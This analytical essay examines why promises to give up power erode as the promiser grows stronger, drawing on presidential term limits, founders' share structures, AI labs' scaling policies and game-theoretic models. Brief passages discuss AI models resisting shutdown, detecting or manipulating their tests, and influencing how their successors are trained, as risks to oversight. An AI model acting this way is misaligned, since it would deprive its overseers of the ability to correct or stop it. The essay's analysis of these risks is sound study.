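# Making promises to step aside hold as the promiser's power grows

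## What a promise to step aside contains

A promise to step aside is a commitment to give up power, office, control or continued operation once a stated condition holds. Presidents make such promises when they accept term limits. Company founders make them when they agree that their extra votes will eventually expire, and some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have promised to stop building stronger systems if their precautions become inadequate for the dangers. Developers also train AI systems to let people switch them off, which resembles a promise in some respects. The promiser has to act on the promise later, often after gaining a good deal of power.

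Abdoulaye Wade became president of Senegal in 2000 after a long career in opposition. A year later he had the constitution amended to limit presidents to two terms. The limit would not affect him for years, and it gave voters a reason to trust a new president with the office. *Senegal's Two-Term President Wade Hopes to Win a Third Time* (Epatko, 2012) reports that in 2007, the year of his re-election, he said he would not run a third time and that the constitution did not allow it. By early 2012 Wade, at 85, was campaigning for a third term. He now argued that the term he won in 2007 counted as his first, because he had won in 2000 under an earlier constitution. The headline of The World's *Senegal President Abdoulaye Wade* (2013) gives his change of mind as "I said it. Now I unsay it." The country's highest court accepted his argument, but he lost the run-off that March with 34 percent of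 the vote.

### The parts of a promise

The *promiser* is the person, company or AI model that is to step aside, here Wade. The *trigger* is the event, date or finding that obliges the promiser to step aside, here the end of a second term. The *judge of the trigger* is whoever decides whether it has occurred. In Senegal that was the Constitutional Council, which critics accused of bias because Wade had appointed all five of its judges, according to JURIST's *Senegal high court allows president to run for third term* (2012).

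The *enforcer* is whoever can make the promiser comply or punish a refusal. Wade pointed to the electorate, telling an interviewer in WRVO's *At 85, Senegal's Defiant President Seeks A New Term* (2012) that whether he had two mandates or five was a question for the Senegalese people. The *penalty* is what the promiser loses by refusing. Wade's was small because he would have left office in 2012 either way, and he mostly risked his reputation and the country's peace.

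The *amendment rule* sets out how the promise can be changed and who controls that process. It can matter more than all the other parts, because a promiser who controls it may be able to change them too. In June 2011 Wade proposed lowering the share of votes needed for a first-round victory from 50 percent to 25, and dropped the plan only after violent protests. Eight months later he led the first round with just under 35 percent, which would have won him a third term without a run-off under the proposed rule.

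### Four kinds of promise

Two of the four kinds below involve AI, so some terms need defining. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs score better on examples or tasks. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a model that already works. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and an AI lab is an organisation that builds such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

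The simplest promise to step aside is a leader's public pledge to resign. A founder's sunset clause applies to companies with dual-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others for the same economic stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that without such shares, the founders' combined stake would give them only a limited voice once public shareholders arrived. A sunset clause ends this extra voting power on a date or event unless someone renews it.

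A scaling commitment is an AI company's promise to pause training or release if a model's dangers exceed what its safeguards can handle. In the general form given by a Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place or delay its work. A lab can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it. Anthropic (2023) adopted one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause whenever its ability to scale up its models outstripped its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

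The fourth kind, a shutdown disposition, is an AI model's tendency to allow or resist being switched off. Only a tendency to allow shutdown resembles a promise to step aside.

| Part | Personal pledge to resign | Founder's sunset clause | Scaling commitment | Shutdown disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promiser | A leader in office | A founder with high-vote shares | An AI lab | An AI model |
| Trigger | A date or the end of a term | A date or event named in the company's charter | A finding that dangers outrun safeguards | A decision by authorised people to switch the model off |
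| Judge of the trigger | In practice the leader, though anyone can read a calendar | The company, and a court in a dispute | Usually the lab's own executives | The operators, though the model's behaviour depends on whether it registers the instruction as genuine |
| Enforcer | Voters, party, legislature | Courts, at a shareholder's request | A regulator where a law applies; otherwise staff, customers and public opinion | Whoever controls the computers the model runs on |
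| Amendment rule | None; the leader can take back the pledge | A change of charter, on which the founder's own votes may count | A decision by the lab's board | Further training, by the developer or anyone else who holds the weights |
| Penalty | Lost reputation and votes | A court order; the extra votes may lapse by themselves | Lost trust, and fines where a law provides for them | Retraining or deletion, if either works as a penalty at all |

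A good sunset clause requires the least action from the promiser. If the charter converts the founder's shares on a fixed date, the founder loses control unless they act to keep it, whereas a president or a lab has to do something to give it up.

In a voluntary scaling commitment, the same company can make the promise, judge whether its trigger has been met, and control how it is amended. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that controls who sits on the board. In some cases the company must also bring in outside reviewers, who may publish their disagreement but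 cannot block the company's decisions.

### Five ways a promise can fail

*Open breach* is the plainest way to break the promise. The trigger has occurred, the rule is unchanged, and the promiser stays anyway. Presidents almost never do this to a constitutional limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed presidents' attempts since 2000 to outstay their terms, covering 234 incumbents in 106 countries. The attempts "never involve ignoring the constitution outright", Versteeg said in an article from the University of Virginia School of Law, but two-thirds of the presidents who tried succeeded. Presidents probably avoid a flagrant breach because it would give judges, soldiers and rivals the same excuse to act at the same moment. A personal pledge has no law behind it and is easier to break openly. In 2007 Wade had said both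 that he would not run and that he legally could not. He withdrew the pledge himself, but he needed a court to get round the legal claim.

A promiser can also *rewrite the rule*. Yoweri Museveni of Uganda asked voters in his 2001 manifesto for "the last presidential term", words that a former presidential candidate later quoted back at him (Kakande, *Museveni Reminded Of Pledge To Step Down*, 2004). According to the German broadcaster DW, parliament removed the two-term limit in 2005 and the age limit of 75 in 2017, both times to let Museveni run again. He took the oath for a seventh consecutive term in May 2026 (DW, *Uganda at a crossroads as Museveni begins new term*, 2026).

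A promiser may rewrite a rule because it was badly made rather than to evade it, and judgements of Anthropic's policy differ on this point. The 2023 text contained both the commitment to pause and a procedure for changing the policy, with a warning that the testing rules in particular would probably change. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a new version. Anthropic says that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the field to careless ones, so it cannot commit unilaterally to all the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It kept a narrower commitment to delay in certain circumstances. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had told him that the policy bound the company to the mast. People who relied on the pause clause had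 reason to feel that the company had broken its word, although the 2023 text also gave notice that the commitment could change. Because the company's own board could rewrite the promise, it was never much stronger than the board's wish to keep it.

*Reinterpreting the trigger* leaves the text alone and disputes whether its condition has been met. Wade did this with Senegal's constitution, and I-CONnect's *Senegal Court Clears Wade for Third Term* (2012) called his reading "somewhat tortured, though not insane". The method works best when whoever judges the trigger is friendly to the promiser. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts have mostly validated presidents' attempts to stay, which contradicts much earlier writing on courts as guardians of term limits. Precise triggers should help. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, argue that the clarity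 of term limits very likely makes them easier to enforce. But Senegal's limit was clearly two terms, and Wade still disputed when the counting began.

Scaling commitments leave far more room for interpretation than presidential term limits, which can be checked by counting terms. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns models that speed up AI research. It depends partly on whether the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, with automation plausibly responsible. In July 2026 the company revised the wording so that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nothing in the revision points to bad faith, but an outsider checking such a threshold would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without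 the tools.

A promiser who *delays* accepts the promise but postpones the date. Macky Sall, who beat Wade in 2012 after promising that no leader would serve more than two terms, reached his own limit in 2024. Three weeks before the vote to choose his successor, he postponed it by decree, and the National Assembly then put it off until December. The Constitutional Council, which had cleared Wade, overturned the postponement, and an opposition candidate won the election in March. When a promise depends on a finding rather than a date, the promiser can delay it by checking less often. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months, as well as after each fourfold increase in effective computing power. The 2024 version extended the interval to six months, on the ground that the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a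 sensible reason, but the change also means that a worrying result could arrive three months later.

The last way is to *leave in name while keeping control through a proxy*. Vladimir Putin handed the Russian presidency to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008, served as prime minister under him, and took it back in 2012. A founder can do something similar by giving up the title of chief executive but keeping the votes that choose the next one. For AI models, this is so far a worry about the future. Anthropic lists the risk that models used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained. A model that did this and then let people switch it off would have stepped aside in little more than name.

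### Why an untested promise tells us little

Suppose that half the presidents in some group would leave when their limit arrived and half would find a way to stay. For the first nine years of a ten-year limit they all behave identically, because they don't yet have to do anything to keep the promise. Someone who watches one of them for nine years and sees no breach should still put the chance of a peaceful exit at one in two, because that record is equally likely for a president who will leave and one who will stay (a likelihood ratio of one).

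Rewriting a promise early makes it harder to know whether the promise would have held, because the promiser may never face the test. Anthropic said it dropped its unilateral commitment because one lab might pause while rivals continued without strong safeguards. By its own account, that situation "has not yet arisen", so nobody learned whether the original commitment would have survived it.

Some evidence of whether a promise will be kept is available before it comes due. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Money set aside for that purpose would be some evidence that the lab meant to pause, since otherwise it would have little reason to set it aside. Observers can also see from the start who controls the rule for amending the promise. A fair count of kept promises has to leave out everyone who died, lost an election or sold the company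 before the condition for stepping aside was met.

### Where the comparison strains

An AI model's disposition to accept shutdown is a promise only by analogy. Wade chose to give his word, he knew what he would give up by keeping it, and the people who heard it could blame him if he broke it. A model doesn't acquire its disposition this way. Its developer picks the examples and the scoring, and training adjusts the weights until the model tends to comply when people move to switch it off. The model may also output a sentence agreeing to shutdown, but training produced that sentence too, and it is weak evidence of what the model would do with more power.

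The amendment rule is also reversed. Wade could work to change a limit that others relied on, whereas a model's developer both relies on the disposition and can rewrite it. That is often safer, but anyone who obtains the weights can rewrite the disposition too. Anthropic judged in 2023 that others could almost certainly remove trained safeguards for less than 1 percent of the original cost of training, and the Carnegie Endowment primer makes the same point about training models to refuse harmful requests. Neither was writing about shutdown, but it would be surprising if a tendency instilled by similar methods proved much harder to remove.

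A model is easier to study than a president in one respect, because researchers can stage the event that should make it step aside thousands of times, while a country sees each president reach a term limit at most once. These trials are informative to the extent that the model behaves the same way in staged and real shutdowns, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

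## Why keeping the promise gets harder as power grows

Once the trigger has occurred, the promiser has to choose between leaving and staying. Leaving has a payoff of its own, perhaps a pension and a quiet life. Staying brings the benefits of power, but enforcers may act, and people who remember the promise will trust the promiser less. On a common scale, the promiser leaves if

B ≤ E + qL + R

where B is the gain from staying, E is the payoff from leaving, q is the chance that enforcers succeed, L is what the promiser loses if they do, and R is the value of a reputation for keeping promises. The formula counts B in full even when the enforcers win, so L has to include whatever part of B they take back.

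Growing power usually raises B, because a larger office or company is worth more to whoever runs it. It also tends to lower q. After ten years a president has appointed many of the judges and generals, and a company that supplies half an industry can make closing it very expensive for everyone else.

B can come from good intentions as well as greed. A president may sincerely believe that her successor would wreck the economy, and a lab's executives may think that their rivals are more reckless than they are. They will count the harm they expect to prevent as a gain from staying, and that gain also rises with power. The terms apply to an AI model only if training has produced something that works like preferences, which the theory of the off-switch game assumes from the start.

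### A worked example

Suppose that when the promiser signs, B is 10, E is 3, q is 0.8, L is 15 and R is 2. The right-hand side is 3 + 12 + 2 = 17, so the promise holds with a margin of 7. By the time the promise comes due, B has risen to 30 and q has dropped to 0.3. The right-hand side is now 3 + 4.5 + 2 = 9.5, well below B, so the promiser stays.

Either change alone would have broken the promise. It fails once B passes 17 if q stays at 0.8, or once q drops below one third if B stays at 10.

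| Term | At signing | When the promise falls due | Value that would restore the promise by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, gain from staying | 10 | 30 | 9.5 |
| E, payoff from leaving | 3 | 3 | 23.5 |
| q, chance that enforcers succeed | 0.8 | 0.3 | None |
| L, loss if they succeed | 15 | 15 | About 83 |
| R, value of reputation | 2 | 2 | 22.5 |

No value of q is high enough. Even if the enforcers were certain to win, the right-hand side would reach only 20, because the penalty was set when staying was worth 10. Better enforcement helps only if the penalty grows along with the prize. Raising both requires a much smaller penalty than raising L alone. With q back at 0.8, a penalty of just over 31 would be enough.

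These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure R for a real president to one decimal place. There is some evidence about q. The success rate that Versteeg and colleagues found among presidents who tried to outstay their terms would put q near one in three for that group. But presidents who expected to fail probably didn't try, so q for a typical president should be higher.

### Why good intentions are not enough

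The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up some of its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it is more convincing than one that vows to hold its ground. But rulers often have the means to restore the options they gave up. Buckley and Rasmusen (2000), in *The Uneasy Case for the Flat Tax*, raise this problem for theories in which citizens give a ruler a monopoly of violence in exchange for safety. They ask what stops the ruler from turning on the citizens after they have disarmed.

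A ruler with good motives faces a version of this problem too. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that does not want houses on a flood plain, but would build dams and levees to protect any houses that were there. It can announce that it will never build them, but people who expect it to give in once the houses exist will build anyway, and the government will then pay for the levees. Patents pose the same problem. A government wants inventors to expect protection, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it freely.

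Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This happens because people make early choices based on what they expect the government to do later. When the later date arrives, the government takes those choices as given, so it ignores how expectations of its policy shaped them. Kydland and Prescott show that choosing afresh at each date gives the best overall result only if expectations have no effect on the earlier choices or that effect makes no difference to welfare.

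Their main example concerns inflation. They assume that unemployment follows

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is the normal rate of unemployment and λ is a positive number. If λ is 0.5 and people expect stable prices, a surprise 4 percent inflation cuts unemployment by two points. The government is therefore tempted to spring the surprise, but people see the temptation and raise their expectations until there is nothing left to gain from surprising them. Unemployment ends up back at u*, with higher inflation than anyone wanted.

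For a promise to step aside, the trust that people extend at signing is the equivalent of the early choice. Suppose investors' confidence in a founder's sunset clause is worth 50 to the company. Ten years later the company has already had the 50, whether the founder leaves or stays, so it isn't in the inequality, and a promise that was well worth making may still not be worth keeping.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggest, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. A similar delay on amendments to a term limit would stop a president from changing the rule in the last months of a final term. He could still get around the delay by starting three years early, and it would do little if he could repeal it by the ordinary procedure.

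A promiser that would keep its word also has trouble proving it. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, point out that an ill-motivated president can say everything a public-spirited one can. Voters who cannot tell them apart may deny both presidents powers they would gladly give the public-spirited one. An honest promiser therefore has its own reason to want a binding promise.

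### Bargains with a rising power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One reason he gives is the commitment problem, in which a promise both sides want fails because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Suppose everyone can see that a weak state will be much stronger next year. Both it and its neighbour would prefer a lasting peaceful settlement to a war, but the rising state has no way to bind itself not to demand better terms once it is stronger. If the neighbour expects to lose enough, it attacks while the rising state is still weak.

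The two states in this model know each other's motives perfectly, and neither needs to be especially greedy. Fearon gives the example of Russia before the First World War, whose leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an Austrian and German attack. But once Russia had grown stronger, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy despite the promise, and Austria would have had to accept it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to refrain from using them to press for more, and war followed that winter.

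Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several such failures have a common cause: power shifts by more, within a single round of bargaining, than the two sides save by not fighting. In his simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, bargaining breaks down when

Δ(1 − d) > d

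If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the critical value of Δ is 0.25. The two sides can still settle when the rising side's chance of winning grows from 40 to 60 percent, but not when it grows from 40 to 70 percent.

Slower growth is easier to bargain over, but the original promise may still be broken. Powell describes a model, also by Fearon, in which each piece of territory a state gains makes it a little stronger. As long as its strength never jumps suddenly, the states never fight. The rising state asks for a bit more each time, as much as its neighbour will accept. Enforcers of a promise to step aside could lose in the same way, by tolerating a series of small extensions, none of them worth a confrontation.

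The promiser can address this problem by giving up some of its new power. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to transfer or limit the sources of its power, since this could spare it an attack, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. A president could similarly let someone else appoint judges. This keeps q in the inequality from falling, but it has to happen early, while the president still needs to persuade people.

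*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies the argument to a state close to building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems add significantly to the risk that a rival would attack first. Whether they do would depend on how large and sudden a military advantage the rival expected, and on whether it thought an attack could prevent that advantage.

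If the promiser values power at 30 and everyone else loses 100 if it stays, they could in principle pay it 40 to leave. The political Coase theorem holds that such deals will always happen if bargaining is costless. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued against it in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), because nobody stands above the state to enforce the contract. A ruler who takes the money first can keep the power too. If he hands over power first, the new rulers can stop paying, because they now control the courts and the treasury. Raising E therefore requires a second promise, a problem that exit guarantees for departing leaders try to solve.

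*The Political Coase Theorem* tested part of this reasoning in a laboratory experiment. Overall, players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some of them had those options or when using them meant redistributing power. That supports the basic mechanism, although players in a laboratory cannot choose who enforces their commitments, which a promiser with enough power may be able to do.

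### Rulers who gain by being removable

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England had found a way round the problem after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had borrowed money and then changed the terms in their own favour. Once Parliament had to consent to changes, lenders could trust the Crown with much larger sums, so the Crown gained from losing the power to change the terms alone. In the article's abstract, reproduced in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, they write that rules a sovereign can easily revise have very different effects from the same rules when he cannot revise them.

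Later work has qualified this account. Woodruff (2010) cites David Stasavage's reply that a bar on repudiating debts does nothing to ensure that the government can raise the taxes to pay them. The value of a veto depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. If a president stays in office by default, a legislature's power to block new laws won't remove him. Woodruff also draws on Jacob Hacker's research on the American welfare state, which shows that unamended rules can stop protecting people as circumstances change. The penalty of 15 in the worked example fails in this way because the prize has tripled while the rule has stayed the same.

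Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, offers a reason why even an autocrat might want someone to be able to remove him. To win power, a leader needs captains to fight for him, and they fight because he promises them a share of the revenue afterwards. After the victory, he can rule without them until the next challenger appears. This is a promise to pay rather than to leave, but either kind gets harder to keep once the leader no longer needs the people he promised.

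In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 per year (taking a year as the unit of time), and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5. If the ruler and every rival have 30 captains each, the ruler wins half of his battles and has to pay each captain at least 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, or 75 in total. The 15 a year that he keeps is worth 100 to him, allowing for the risk of defeat and a discount rate of 5 percent.

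Now suppose he pays nobody. If the captains can only stay at home when the next challenger arrives, he keeps the full 90 a year until then, which is worth 360, more than the 100 he gets by paying. The captains can work this out in advance, so they never join him. If they can instead depose him the moment he cheats, cheating is worth nothing, and he will prefer to pay. Myerson calls the first arrangement a weak court and the second a strong court. In his example, a leader with a weak court cannot raise any force once rivals have more than about 16 captains. With a strong court, the limit is about 38. If the leader's captains never talk to one another, the limit is only about 12, because he can cheat them one at a time.

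A weak court works only because the ruler expects to need his captains again. If challenges become very rare, such a court can support only a small force, and only against small rivals. Power often makes challenges rarer, so a promiser that has outgrown its rivals needs stronger enforcement than it did when it was weak.

Meng reaches a compatible conclusion about dictatorships in general in *Accessing the State*. She argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. By that standard, a council that meets monthly but controls no ministry or budget would constrain the leader very little.

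Myerson's result is hard to use in defense of promises to step aside, because the court it describes enforces the leader's debts to his own supporters, whose income lasts only as long as he stays in power. They have good reason to depose a leader who stops paying them, but very little reason to depose one who pays well and refuses to retire. Whether a court will enforce a term limit therefore depends on what its members would lose if the leader left.

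### Enforcers who have to act together

So far we have treated q as a single number, but it usually depends on what many people expect of each other. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. He concludes that limits on officials last only if officials have an interest in respecting them. That interest depends partly on whether citizens would react together to a breach, which is hard to arrange because their positions differ.

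A small example shows how sensitive q can be. Suppose that an army officer gains 4 by joining a successful move against a president who overstays, loses 12 by joining a failed one, and gets nothing by staying out. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75 percent. If all the officers put it at 70 percent, none of them joins and the move fails, but if they all put it at 80 percent, they all join and it succeeds. So even a president who couldn't defeat the officers can survive by making each of them slightly unsure of the others, perhaps by buying off a few or reading their messages.

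A clear public limit works against this because it gives everyone the same moment to act. Myerson traces the general idea to Schelling's work on focal points, features of a situation that lead people to expect the same behaviour of one another. Dragu and Polborn apply similar reasoning to the administrators who carry out a ruler's orders. If everyone knows the law, and knows that everyone else knows it, an official asked to do something illegal can expect colleagues to refuse too. Dragu and Polborn therefore suggest that publicising human rights laws could improve compliance.

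Scaling commitments look weak by this measure. Employees at an AI lab might each suspect that a model has crossed a danger threshold without knowing whether their colleagues read the evidence the same way. Unless someone announces a finding, there may never be a moment that prompts them all to act.

Coordination also protects whoever is already in charge, since people obey a ruler partly because they expect others to obey him. In Myerson's example, captains have no reason to follow a challenger who will attract fewer than about six of them, even if he offers them the whole revenue. But these expectations can change quickly. A promiser may look secure for years and then face united opposition within a week, so enforcement does not always weaken steadily as power grows.

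### When reputation and dependence win

Every promise to step aside would eventually fail as the promiser grew stronger if B grew while everything on the other side stayed the same or shrank, but R and L can grow too. In the worked example, B rose by 20 and the expected penalty qL fell by 7.5. The original margin of 7 offset part of that combined change of 27.5, so the promise would have survived if R had risen by 20.5.

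Repeated dealings can produce an increase of that size. Suppose that a reputation for keeping promises brings the promiser 2.5 a year, starting next year, through cheaper loans and easier hiring. If the promiser values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, the stream is worth 22.5, exactly the amount needed. At 50 percent, it is worth only 2.5 and the promise fails. Economists who followed up Kydland and Prescott's work similarly found that a patient enough policymaker can keep a promise without a binding rule, because breaking it would change what people expect from then on.

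A promise to step aside is more likely to hold if its maker will still need other people's trust afterwards. A lab that pauses training still has customers to win and staff to hire, and it will probably want governments to believe its next safety claim. A president who retires at 80 has few deals left to make, although his party may have many and can press him to leave office. Size helps if it brings more of these future dealings, but not much if the people involved have no alternative, as when a company is the only supplier of something they need.

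Concern for reputation can also discourage a leader from stepping aside. Fearon observes that states sometimes fight costly wars to avoid looking easy to push around, and a leader who steps aside under pressure may worry about giving the same impression. His more serious objection concerns final moves, which leave the other side unable to retaliate. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can't keep the peace between them, however much they value the future, because the victim would be dead. If breaking a promise would give someone permanent control, R may be close to zero just when B is largest.

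Dependence on staff, investors or allies mainly affects L, but it also affects q. A large company may need thousands of specialists who could resign, and a government may need investors who could take their money elsewhere. Myerson's *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (2008) models a ruler who can attract more investment by liberalising, since investors then have less fear that he will seize their assets. Liberalising raises his revenue but also his risk of losing power. A ruler who needs the money badly enough will accept some of that risk, but one who discovers oil may no longer have enough reason to do so.

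These people also have to want the promise kept. Employees who hold shares in an AI lab might lose a great deal from a long pause, and if so, their support adds to B. Allies who owe their jobs to a president have similar reasons to keep him in office. Dependence holds a promiser to its word when the people it needs want it to leave, can act together, and are hard to replace. A lab that came to rely on software for most of its engineering could ignore threats of resignation much more easily.

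The promise is most likely to erode when the promiser's power arrives suddenly, the penalty for breaking it stays fixed, and a successful breach would leave nobody able to retaliate. Reputation and dependence are most likely to preserve it when power grows gradually and the promiser keeps needing new cooperation from people who can refuse. A listed company that returns to the same lenders every year is close to this second case, and a ruler who controls the army and lives on oil revenue is about as far from it as possible.

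## Presidents and constitutional term limits

Presidents provide most of the evidence on what happens to promises to step aside once the promiser is powerful. Hundreds have reached the end of their last permitted term, and what they did next is on the public record. Ginsburg and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the constitutions since 1789 that gave the head of state a fixed term also limited the number of terms. The average stay these limits permitted rose from just over four years in 1875 to nearly eight in 2006.

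### How often presidents try to stay

Versteeg and colleagues took every country that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000 and found the year each incumbent's last permitted term was due to end. This gave them 234 cases in 106 countries. Each case is an expiry date, so a leader who wins an extension can appear again when the new date arrives, as Álvaro Uribe of Colombia does in 2006 and 2010. They then read news reports and earlier studies to establish what each president did as the date approached.

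The researchers counted any formal step, such as starting an amendment or bringing a court case, as an attempt to stay in office. For vaguer proposals, they asked whether the incumbent had taken concrete steps and whether the idea had caused unrest. They counted Frederick Chiluba of Zambia because he backed an amendment and harassed its opponents, although he dropped it the day before it was due in parliament. They did not count Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because she never took up her supporters' 2012 suggestion of a third term, which drew large protests. They left out cases that were still open in August 2018, such as that of Xi Jinping. China had already removed his term limit, but his existing term ran until 2023.

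They counted 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. The one-third figure presumably excludes presidents who died, lost an election or otherwise left early, since 60 is only a quarter of the 234 presidents. That would mean about 180 reached their limit. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to help a past or future president rather than the incumbent. The 40 successes include Wade, who won in court but lost the election, so that count is slightly generous.

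Such counts cannot distinguish presidents who wanted to stay but left quietly because they saw it was hopeless from those who were glad to retire. The term limit made a difference only for the first group.

### Five routes around a limit

| Main route | Attempts | Successes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Rwanda, 2015 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | Bolivia, 2009–2013 |
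| Have a court reinterpret or remove the limit | 6 | 5 | Nicaragua, 2009 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 | Kenya, 2002 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 | Angola, 2002–2012 |

Rwanda had made its presidential term limit harder to amend than most of its constitution. A change needed the support of three-quarters of each chamber of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. In 2015, after 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again, parliament easily passed an amendment and more than 98 percent of voters approved it. The amendment allowed him one more seven-year term, followed by two five-year terms under a new limit, so he could remain president until 2034.

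Among presidents who tried to amend the constitution, those who asked for the most did best. All 16 attempts classed as proposals to abolish the limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that the wording made the difference. A president who is sure of his support will probably try to abolish the limit, so a more modest proposal is often a sign that he is short of votes.

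Evo Morales took the second route in Bolivia. He won the presidency in 2005 and oversaw a new constitution, which took effect in 2009 and allowed two consecutive terms. He won again that December. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term did not count because he had won it under the old constitution, which left him free to run in 2014. This route has never failed in court. But few presidents would choose it just to stay in office, because an assembly with the power to rewrite everything is hard to control. In Zimbabwe, for example, the new constitution that Robert Mugabe allowed introduced the country's first presidential term limit.

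Nicaragua's constitution barred Daniel Ortega from serving consecutive terms, so in 2009 he asked the Supreme Court to set the limit aside. The judges concluded that the limit violated the right to take part in politics on equal terms, because it applied to presidents but not to legislators. They added that it came from a 1995 amendment, which could not override the principles of the original 1987 constitution. They also said that enforcing it would cause Ortega's "political death". He won again in 2011, and an amendment abolished the limit in 2014.

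Controlled successors have been much less reliable. Daniel arap Moi had led Kenya since 1978 when he reached his term limit in 2002. He chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta as his party's candidate, believing that he could guide Kenyatta. The senior politicians he had passed over left the party and joined the opposition, which won the presidency and parliament. Even a successor who wins may disappoint his patron, because once in office he no longer needs the patron's help. The outgoing president therefore faces a commitment problem too, as the person relying on the promise.

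In Angola, José Eduardo dos Santos was due to leave in 2002, the year a long civil war ended. The government kept saying the country needed more time to prepare for an election, and the next one that could have replaced him was in 2012. By then a new constitution had also reset the count of his terms. Postponement has worked every time, but it usually gains a president only a year or two, and he needs real instability to make the excuse believable.

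### Why protest has worked better than litigation

Fifteen of the 40 attempts at amendment failed. In 12 cases the president met more resistance than he expected, in two his own party turned against him, and in one a court stopped him.

In 2002, Bakili Muluzi of Malawi proposed abolishing the limit, and the proposal fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament. He then proposed a bill allowing just one more term, which should have been easier to pass. But churches, students, civil society groups and foreign donors had begun to work together against him, and they were joined by business people who hoped to win more government contracts under someone else. Opposition parties that had backed the first bill refused to support the second, which never got out of committee. Such proposals have a perfect record only if Malawi is classed by this second attempt, since the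 first was defeated in a vote.

In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré appeared to have the votes in 2014 to change the presidential term limit. Some of his allies had already left to form their own party. Tens of thousands of people protested, and some burned down the parliament building. The army forced him to resign after 27 years in power.

Presidents may misjudge their support because people who fear a government tend to tell pollsters that they like it. An amendment also gives these people a single grievance and a date to organize around. They can then coordinate, as Weingast's theory requires, though in most of these countries people did so only after the president had moved to stay in office.

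### The Colombian exception

Colombia's 1991 constitution allowed presidents a single four-year term. In 2004 Congress amended it to let President Álvaro Uribe serve a second. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment, reasoning that voters would still choose freely and that the institutions meant to check him would keep their powers. Before his second term ended, Congress approved a referendum on allowing a third.

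On 26 February 2010 the court blocked it, ruling by 7 to 2 that the procedure had been defective and by 5 to 4 that a third term would "substitute" the constitution rather than amend it. Under the second argument, Congress and the voters can amend parts of a constitution, but only a constituent assembly can replace the whole. A third term amounted to replacement because the constitution's checks depended on a president making only a limited number of appointments. After 12 years he would have chosen many of the people who were supposed to restrain him.

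Uribe stepped down, although some polls had put his approval near 90 percent. Legal scholars have paid most attention to the substitution argument, but the court accepted it by only a single vote. The procedural ruling would have stopped the referendum even without it, and with the election due in May, there was little time to start again.

The court was also unusually hard for one president to capture. Colombia's Senate elects its nine judges for single eight-year terms, and the president nominates candidates for only three of the seats. The value of q in the earlier inequality was still high when the case reached the court, but the judges were probably right that it would not have stayed high through another term.

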